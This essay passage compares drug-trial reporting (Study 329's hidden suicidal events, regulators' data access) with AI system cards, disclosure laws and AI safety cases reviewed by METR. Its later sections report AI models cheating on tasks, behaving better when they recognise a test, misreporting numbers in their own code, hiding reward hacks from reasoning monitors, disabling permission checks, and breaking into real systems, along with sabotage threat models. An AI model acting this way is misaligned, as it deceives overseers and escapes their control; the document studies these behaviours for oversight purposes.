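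In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective. They needed only the clinical study report and its appendices to reject the claim that it worked. On the protocol's main depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily explain this 1.6-point difference, and the company had designed the trial to detect a difference of 4 points.

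The favourable results came from four other measures that were not in the protocol. According to the CSR, these measures came from an analysis plan that the company had developed about two months before it learned which patients had taken which drug. But the plan was not in the CSR, and Le Noury and colleagues could not get it from GSK despite repeated requests. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether staff chose the four measures before or after seeing the results.

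Harms were harder to count. These are the numbers of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in each account:

| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's count in the CSR | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues' recount from the CSR | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The recount includes one possible case on imipramine and one on placebo. It is higher partly because it covers the one to two weeks when patients came off their drug. The company had assigned those weeks to a later phase of the study, so problems that arose then did not appear in the totals for the first eight weeks.

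Several people had classified these events before anyone counted them. Investigators at the hospitals described each event and judged whether it was serious and whether the drug had caused it. Company staff then assigned each description a standard term from their own coding dictionary, and coded most of the suicidal events as "emotional lability". The protocol had not specified which dictionary to use. For the reanalysis, Le Noury and her colleague David Healy recoded the investigators' descriptions using the now-standard dictionary, without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

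If paroxetine and placebo were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about one time in five, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 2 about one time in fifty. Le Noury and colleagues did no such tests on harms, because they knew of no valid way to interpret them. They acknowledged that other reasonable choices about three of the cases, or about the weeks of withdrawal, would give different totals.

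The journal article hid other harms by grouping and splitting them. It counted psychiatric problems together with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" events and reported 115 on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Without the headaches and dizziness, the figures are 61 and 15, about four times as many. The article also listed only problems that affected at least 5% of patients. If 12 of the 93 patients on paroxetine had become agitated, and coders had recorded 4 as agitated, 4 as nervous and 4 as anxious, a problem that affected 13% of the group would have been left out of the table.

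Le Noury and colleagues checked the case report forms of 31 patients on paroxetine and found 159 adverse events, of which the CSR listed 136. Twelve of the 23 missing events were psychiatric. The CSR also omitted 17 events among 40 patients on imipramine and 10 among 22 on placebo. Most of the patients whose forms were checked had left the trial early, so the rate of missing events may have been lower among the rest.

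*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* credits the forms with allowing the researchers to reclassify events as suicidal, but the recount of 11 came from the CSR itself. Its appendix contained the investigators' original words, and it included written narratives for some of the most serious events. A regulator's reviewer could have made the same recount by reading those pages as well as the summary tables. *Duty to Warn* describes an examination that found the same weakness in CSRs on four antidepressants, where the narratives showed that events labelled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression" were suicide attempts.

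GSK made the forms, about 77,000 pages, available through a remote desktop that displayed one page at a time and did not allow printing. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms the researchers opened. They spent about a thousand hours checking 93 of the 275 forms, and in practice only one person could do most of the work. So a company can comply with a request for data and still make the data very hard to use.

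GSK maintained that the 2001 article reflected its authors' honestly held views and was not false or misleading. The reanalysts also had competing interests. Le Noury and colleagues declared that Healy had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine and that lawyers in a class action over Study 329 had paid another author, Jon Jureidini. They coded blind and published their data for others to check, which makes bias less of a concern.

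The journal has never retracted the article. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal added a notice of concern in 2025, after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, while the journal's review was still under way.

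### Reading reports and reanalysing data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely receives data on individual patients, and its statisticians rerun companies' analyses. The EMA has traditionally relied on companies' reports, though it can ask for more. It began a pilot study of raw data in 2022.

The two agencies reached different conclusions about oseltamivir long before the Cochrane reviewers saw a clinical study report. The FDA's label said that nobody had shown the drug to prevent serious bacterial complications of flu. The European product information stated that it reduced the share of patients who needed antibiotics for complications such as bronchitis. The FDA may have been more cautious because it had access to the data, or it may simply have demanded stronger evidence.

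The FDA had access to the paroxetine data but did not find the problem at once. In October 2002 one of its doctors, Andrew Mosholder, finished reviewing GSK's trials in children and adolescents and saw no need for the company to commit to any particular further studies (Mosholder, 2002, *Clinical Review*). The FDA did ask GSK what the term "emotional lability" covered, and the answer revealed the suicidal events. Questioning the label was useful because data on 93 patients are of little help if the reviewer analyses them under the company's headings.

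In June 2003 the FDA warned doctors about an increased risk of possibly suicidal events in one of three paediatric trials. According to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Deliberates Suicidality in Children on Antidepressants*, the British regulator went further on the same finding and, without waiting for a full reanalysis, told doctors not to use paroxetine for depression in children.

The FDA's slower approach produced better evidence. It had specialists at Columbia University classify the descriptions of possible suicidal events without knowing which drug the patients had taken. Its staff then combined 24 trials of antidepressants in young people and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% on placebo. In October 2004 the agency ordered its strongest warning for all antidepressants. *Duty to Warn* questions whether this reclassification fully solved the problem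 of mislabelled events, citing Study 329 as an example.

Mosholder had reached a similar conclusion months earlier. Nobody had yet coded the events systematically, so his superiors considered the data too preliminary and did not let him present his findings to a public meeting of advisers in February 2004. He testified that September at the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' hearing, *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2004). His superiors' objection was scientifically reasonable, but the delay left doctors without a warning they could have used. As at Millstone and Boeing, the organisation had the information but did not act on it promptly.

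A regulator that reanalyses data can find mistakes in the company's calculations and test other choices about which patients to count. Reanalysis takes far more work than reading a report, and outsiders cannot check it if the data stay secret. In the early 2010s the FDA treated CSRs and patients' data largely as trade secrets. The EMA had less data than the FDA but released its reports on request, so the oseltamivir reviewers learned more from the EMA.

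Outside reanalysis is also useful for trials that no company controls. In *Restoring STAR\*D*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed patients' data from an influential, publicly funded trial of antidepressant treatment strategies because its main publications had departed from the protocol's analysis plan. Commercial interest therefore can't be the only reason researchers depart from their plans.

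### Publication rules and AI drafting in 2026

In October 2016, the EMA began publishing CSRs on its website instead of only releasing them on request. Its policy covers the main report, protocol, sample case report form and statistical methods, but not the listings of individual patients' data. Companies remove details that might identify patients and can ask to black out commercial secrets. The agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023, starting with new active substances.

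Health Canada has published similar documents since 2019 and releases them for older drugs on request. Both agencies therefore release the parts of a CSR that were enough to reject the claim that paroxetine worked in Study 329. But the recount of suicidal events used a listing of individual patients, which the European policy excludes from publication.

Companies and universities do not always meet even the simpler duty to publish a summary of results. CORE Reference Project's *News Summary July 2026* (2026), a bulletin for people who write CSRs, describes a complaint that half of the drug trial results in Europe were not public, although the law required it. The EMA responded by contacting the organisations responsible and sending national regulators the data they needed to act. European regulators will also publish quarterly figures on how many trials have results available. In Canada,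 under guidance that took effect on 29 July 2026, companies are expected to register their trials and report results in an international registry.

The FDA has moved more slowly on CSRs. A pilot that began in 2018 produced documents for only one drug, and the agency ended it in 2020. In 2025, the FDA began publishing its rejection letters, which explain why it would not approve an application in its current form. It released more than 200 in July, for products it had later approved, and 89 more in September, and promised to publish future letters promptly. FDA staff had found in 2015 that companies' announcements of such letters omitted about 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. The letters are valuable for studying review because they record the faults that reviewers thought serious enough to stop an approval.

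E3 has hardly changed. EMA's *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports* lists the guideline as current, to be read with a later set of questions and answers. *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that in November 2025 ICH adopted a standard template for trial protocols and announced plans for two new guidelines. Neither new guideline replaces E3. The template should make it easier for reviewers, or their software, to compare a protocol with the results.

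Companies already use AI to draft CSRs. Novo Nordisk and Anthropic, which supplies the model, have said that a first draft now takes about ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. That comparison doesn't measure errors. A model that writes from finished tables will repeat whatever classifications the company's staff have made, so a draft of the Study 329 report would have repeated the classification of events as emotional lability. British medicines inspectors have seen cruder faults in AI-written replies to their findings. The CORE Reference Project reports that some replies cited official guidance that does not exist, and some seemed designed to mislead.

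AI could help outsiders more than it helps the companies. Le Noury and colleagues spent a thousand hours on case report forms, much of it finding events and comparing them with a list, which current models can do quickly. A model could also read every narrative in a CSR and flag those that describe a suicide attempt under a milder term. Researchers would still have to check the results, and they would first need the forms in a more usable format than one page at a time on a remote screen.

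## AI system cards and the laws that require them

AI developers began publishing reports on their models before any law required it. In 2019 *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a page or two on what a model was for, what data its makers had used, and how well it worked for different groups of people. Google later noted that the rest of the industry had adopted these model cards. From 2022 OpenAI published longer reports called system cards, which also covered a product's safeguards and likely misuse. Each company decided what to include and when to publish. In 2025 Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* called the report "meager".

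### What the law now requires

Three sets of rules now cover these documents: California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and New York's RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A general safety framework, and a report on each new model | A framework, and a model report that justifies the release | Much the same as in California |
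| Who reads it | The public; a state office also receives incident reports | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public and a new state office |
| What it may leave out | Trade secrets and details that would harm security or public safety | For the AI Office, only what national security law protects | Much the same as in California |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In use since August 2025; the EU can impose fines since August 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

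SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. If they redact anything, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

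A summary of results need not include the reason why those results make a release acceptable. The EU code asks for more. A developer that signs it must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, describe how it reached the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement makes the developer write down possible defeaters of its own argument. (Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act binds the developers of the largest models either way.)

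The code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let the office see what the developer counted as a pass, but if a fault shows up in 5% of outputs, five samples will miss it about 77% of the time. A hundred would miss it less than 1% of the time.

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then amended it to follow California's law closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports.

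None of these regulators has to approve a model before its release. A reactor applicant answers the NRC's questions because it can't get its certificate otherwise, but an AI developer can publish its card and release the model on the same day, so regulators have to rely on penalties afterwards. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and it can also demand further information or test the model itself.

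### The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are one model with two sets of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions in biomedicine and cybersecurity, and organisations working in those fields must apply to use it.

The system card covers dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, the model's behaviour and its possible welfare. Its contents fall into five kinds.

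| Kind of content | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 13 of 16 people in a biology exercise thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | Recalculate the share and its margin of error |
| Test methods | A transcript counts as test-aware if it scores at least 6 out of 10 | Question the cut-off, but not rescore the transcripts |
| Reasons for decisions | The model overestimates how new its ideas are | Ask whether this matters for the threat in question |
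| Facts about training | A general description of the sources of data | Very little |
| Admitted uncertainty | Teams had trouble with the software around the model | Ask whether the scores are too low |

Anthropic used a biology exercise to help decide whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed a threshold it calls CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. In the exercise, teams used the model to work on a problem involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

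Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, a reader can check that the scores rose but not whether they stayed below a limit. At Millstone, anyone could compare the FSAR's 250 hours with the date fuel was moved. For this decision, the limit is a judgement, and Mowshowitz thinks such judgements are usually right but ultimately depend on "vibes".

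The passages on training are the thinnest. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between this part of the card and earlier versions. The September card for the previous model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes training on one of its roughly 210 pages. The data were a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates, filtered the rest, and then trained the model further to follow a published constitution. The page does not give the proportions of the mix, the model's size, or any alternatives the company rejected.

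The September card has about seven more pages on what went wrong with the model's behaviour in training, such as tasks in which it cheated or lied. A reader learns that a training task encouraged cheating, but usually not why the builders chose it.

### What a reader can recompute

Some of the card's arithmetic is easy to check. Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, and with so few participants the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 96%. A reader can also see that the 81% is a share of opinions, because the participants guessed how they would have done without the model. The graders' figure of 15 days is also an estimate.

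Other results come with too little information to recalculate. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety controls, or launched copies of itself with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The summary does not give the total number of monitored completions, so this could mean fewer than 100 cases if there were a million completions, or nearly 100,000 if there were a billion.

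Outsiders can test a model much more easily than a reactor, because they can buy access to it. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), so 1,000 test runs that each produce 50,000 tokens cost $2,000, plus the charge for input tokens, which are cheaper. Outsiders can rerun many of the public benchmarks in the card and try things the developer did not report.

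One such test filled part of a gap in the card. Anthropic's researchers used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether it had recognised a situation as a test and whether this had affected a real choice. They found both in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the card hardly estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

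The day before, peralice (2026) had published a small experiment on that question in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. It gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 tasks with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and needed no access to Anthropic's staff or files. The comparison used a single environment, which peralice chose because it had produced the most telling change before, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

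The same experimenter nearly missed some of the cheating. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost perfectly honest, and when the automatic grader marked a run as cheating, the model's explanation made the grader look wrong. The experimenter then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Outsiders can't repeat the measurement behind the 43%, because it requires access to the model's internal states. They also can't test the unfinished versions from different stages of training, or the "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and which developers use to find out what a model can do. Readers even have to trust that the charts name the right model. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it in June 2026, because charts in three sections had said "Mythos" where they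 should have said "Fable".

The June corrections also updated the card to reflect a product change, in which Anthropic had replaced a safeguard on work to develop advanced AI models with one that sends the request to an Opus model. At Millstone, the plant and its FSAR came to differ over decades. An AI developer can change how its product behaves within days, though it can correct the document just as fast.

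### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published an example of something only a model's builder could have known. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for bad behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the grader's test cases and prints the expected answers.

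In a small training run, Google had mistakenly let a penalty for such shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning. To see why this matters, suppose the model gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if the grader notices a shortcut, which it can do only by reading the model's reasoning.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly and passes 40% of the time | 0.4 |
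| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so this scheme favours shortcuts that the model does not mention. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the penalty looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know what the grader can see.

Google's run had a similar result. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning.

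If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% is based on words rather than shortcuts, so it is a poor guide even to how much less open the model became. A developer who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for those words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

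An outsider with only the finished model could have found some unmentioned shortcuts by comparing the code it wrote with its reasoning. But finding the cause required the history of the run, a comparable run without the mistake, and knowledge of what information the grader had. Customers could not test the result because the run was not part of any released model. Once Google had noticed the mistake, it could explain it in a paragraph, so this was not tacit knowledge that takes years of practice to acquire. A regulator could now ask every developer whether its graders are given the model's reasoning.

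*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It gives both the design rationale and evidence about the rejected alternative. Developers rarely publish comparisons from their own training mistakes.

### Why a trained model has less rationale to record

A reactor designer who adds a valve can write down the reason for it. An AI developer chooses the layout of a neural network, the data and the scoring method. A computer then repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in the network so that its outputs fit the data better or score higher. Nobody picks the individual numbers, and engineers did not choose most of a model's behaviour from a set of options. Even a complete record of the builders' decisions would not explain why Fable 5.2 cheats less when given a line about a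 benchmark.

The difference is one of degree. Reactors and aircraft also behave in ways their designers didn't expect, as the movement of boron and the repeated activations of MCAS showed, but engineers could trace that behavior through known parts to a cause. AI developers have begun to do something similar by examining models' internal states, which is how Anthropic arrived at its 43%, but they are studying a finished object, much as a biologist would.

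Medicine is a closer comparison, because drug makers learn from trials how a drug affects patients. Like a clinical study report, a system card consists mostly of results from tests on a finished product. An important difference is that a pill has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, while Fable 5.2 may behave differently when its instructions mention a test.

The builders still know a good deal that is not in the card, such as which data they tried and dropped, which training runs failed, and which scoring methods produced bad behavior. Most of this could be written down. Collins suggests that scientists should report how many attempts a result took. This would suit training runs well, because a safe model from the first attempt and one from the twentieth may deserve different amounts of confidence.

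Knowledge of how to test a model may be harder to transfer. Testers need to elicit the model's best performance, because a low score may only reflect how they ran the test. Anthropic had to correct its June card because Fable 5 ran a simulated vending business best at "high" effort, not at "max". An outside tester who reasonably chose the highest setting would have underestimated the model. In the phage exercise, too, some of the teams' difficulties came from the product's software rather than the model. People who have worked with a model for months have presumably learned such things without writing them down.

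But outsiders have this skill too. The extra line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour came from one. Both groups can also miss something, as in Cheng's example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model turned out to be exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures this ability did not exist yet.

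Builders sometimes have evidence that they have not looked at. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. The company found three of the cases in July 2026 by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts. These included the fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

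For about seven months, even a candid document about that model could not have mentioned the break-in, because nobody had read the log that recorded it. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The company found the missing files while preparing to show them to METR, which is a point in favour of outside review, although METR had not yet examined them.

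The discovery also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Its September card moved the estimate from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic had earlier reported making errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It now plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly outside the system cards, and it concedes that the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find in tests before release.

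### How complete the cards are

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models and customers' use of them. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power used in training, and about what happened after release.

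The fall partly reflects changes in the 2025 edition, which had new questions and covered several companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its developer disclosed the facts a safety reviewer needs. Even so, the index shows weak disclosure about training, as do the Anthropic cards, where training gets a page.

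STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed in 2025, is narrower and closer to what a reviewer wants. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test represents, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, how they drew out its abilities, how the model and people each performed on the same task, and how they interpreted the result.

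These questions show what Anthropic disclosed about the phage exercise and what it left open. Anthropic reported the scores, the number of participants and the practical problems. The comparison with people working alone is weaker because it depends on estimates. STREAM also calls for developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, which is what Mowshowitz was asking for.

Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint about the largest developers in a 2025 essay, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that they often reported strong scores on dangerous tasks and then concluded that the model was safe without explaining why that followed. In Toulmin's terms, they gave the evidence and the claim but left out the warrant. An outsider can find this fault by reading the report, and a developer can fix it without revealing anything about how it trained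 the model, unless its real reason for calling the model safe is a secret test.

Google's latest report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), goes some way towards making design knowledge reviewable. It has separate sections on how testers drew out the model's abilities in cybersecurity and manipulation, on whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests of weapons knowledge, and on the key assumptions behind the assessment of whether people could lose control of it. Stating assumptions gives reviewers something to challenge. The improvement looks even larger next to the meagre 2025 report.

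Like the German study of drug trials, these studies measure only what companies disclose. None tested reviewers by giving them a card with known faults and counting how many of those faults they found.

### Why developers withhold information

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, data or training method, giving the two usual reasons, "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The practice continues. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

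Companies have a real competitive reason to withhold details, since a rival could copy a good training method from a few pages. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, but IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and has less to lose. The safety reason for withholding is strongest for details of weapons-related tests, which might help someone make a weapon, and for descriptions of safeguards, which might help someone get around them. Publishing test questions also spoils them, because they end up in the training data of later models.

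These arguments apply mainly to publication. They are little reason to withhold the same facts from a regulator who must keep them confidential, and the EU code reflects this distinction by calling for a nearly unredacted report. They also do not justify every omission, since a count of failed training runs, or the score that would have triggered a threshold, would be of little use to a rival or a terrorist.

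Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how carefully a regulator reviews a report. Outsiders can study the NRC's review of NuScale because the agency publishes so much of it. The EU code does not require the AI Office to publish what it asks developers, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether its staff read a model report closely or barely read it, as happened with the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case.

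## AI safety cases: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In a safety case, unlike most system cards, the developer has to explain why its test results make a model safe enough to use, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers. Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. In a risk report, a developer similarly argues how much risk its models pose and why it judges that risk acceptable. METR, a nonprofit, has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews are among the most detailed public reviews of such arguments.

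### From reactors to models

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types: its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first type is the easiest to support with tests, since a model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task presumably can't do the hard version, but the argument will no longer hold once models improve enough.

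The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped to write templates for safety cases. The 2024 template for cyberattacks starts from ways a criminal might use a model. The developer chooses test tasks to represent each one, then uses the model's scores to argue that the model adds no unacceptable risk. The choice of tasks is the weakest part of the argument, because a model's failure on 20 tasks is little evidence about an attack that needs some other skill. In 2025 researchers at the institute also sketched a safety case for debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers. The sketch was useful mainly for listing the problems that were still unsolved.

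In 2025, Habli and colleagues proposed a broader approach called the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers issues such as privacy and fairness as well as safety. An integrated one covers the people and organisations around the software, and a grounded one follows established safety engineering, which fits each argument to a particular use. For example, a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often it would leave out an allergy and whether anyone would notice. A developer's argument that the model can't help to build a weapon doesn't help the hospital with either question. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't write the hospital's argument, because it doesn't know how each customer will use the model.

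No law yet requires a document called a safety case for an AI model. The EU code of practice comes closest by asking developers to justify each release. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has called for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches certain dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic wrote its first risk report in 2025 as practice for duties it might later adopt under its safety policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). It published further reports in February and August 2026.

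### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's pilot report concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, that help cause a later catastrophe. The company described nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Three general claims supported this: the models were unreliable at very complex tasks, they could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and they were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

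METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR read the full report, the shortened public version, and a draft of a separate review by an internal Anthropic team. It also saw samples of raw data from tests of the models' behaviour and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about tests of an early version of Opus 4.

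METR then sent Anthropic what it called an assurance checklist, listing things METR wanted to assume and the company had to confirm or explain. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to quietly perform worse on dangerous tasks. Another was that METR knew of every tool or setting that would make the model more capable. A catch-all item was that Anthropic had shared everything else researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. Such a checklist is an easy way to deal with facts that a company leaves out because nobody asked, and it makes misleading omissions harder to excuse.

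METR also wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A company that wanted to deceive METR could probably still have done so. METR could not directly verify some of the other answers, including the estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than its predecessor.

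The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes, as Google's accidental penalty did. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic had apparently not checked thoroughly before giving its first answer, and a reviewer who saw only the finished document would have had no particular reason to ask.

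### Where METR disagreed

METR accepted the pilot report's conclusion but found faults in its reasoning. An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. Anthropic then addressed many of them and METR added some new ones, which left 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the final version.

The three significant issues were these:

- Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR thought that a model might learn to keep quiet about its goals without ever writing a plan, especially after training that put pressure on its reasoning.
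- Anthropic relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought the model might recognise these as tests, also without writing anything down, and behave better because of it.
- For some of the nine routes to sabotage, Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty. How hard it is to poison a company's training data depends on the company's precautions, which the report didn't describe in enough detail.

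An outsider could have raised the first two objections after reading the public report, though the answers about training strengthened the first. The third is a request for facts that only Anthropic had.

Several minor objections were about whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Anthropic had noted that people could easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions, and took this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR replied that being easy to trick has little to do with being capable, an objection it could make without private data.

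Another of METR's objections now looks weaker. Training had reduced the reward hacks Anthropic caught in the model's code at about the same rate as the mentions of hacking in its written reasoning. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks, but METR did not see why. In a small Google experiment a year later, mentions of hacking fell while signs of hacking rose, which roughly fits the pattern Anthropic had expected from a model learning to hide its hacks. But that was only one experiment, and Anthropic could count only the hacks it had caught.

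METR also asked Anthropic to identify which pieces of evidence would have changed its conclusion if they had turned out differently. A year later, Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the biology tests for Mythos 5.2.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic and METR repeated this process in the spring of 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR received for that work, including five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review that anticipated them.

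The August report described the situation as of 15 July. It covered Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally but had not released. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that the company added to its products and systems.

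METR reviewed two sections of this report under very different conditions. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

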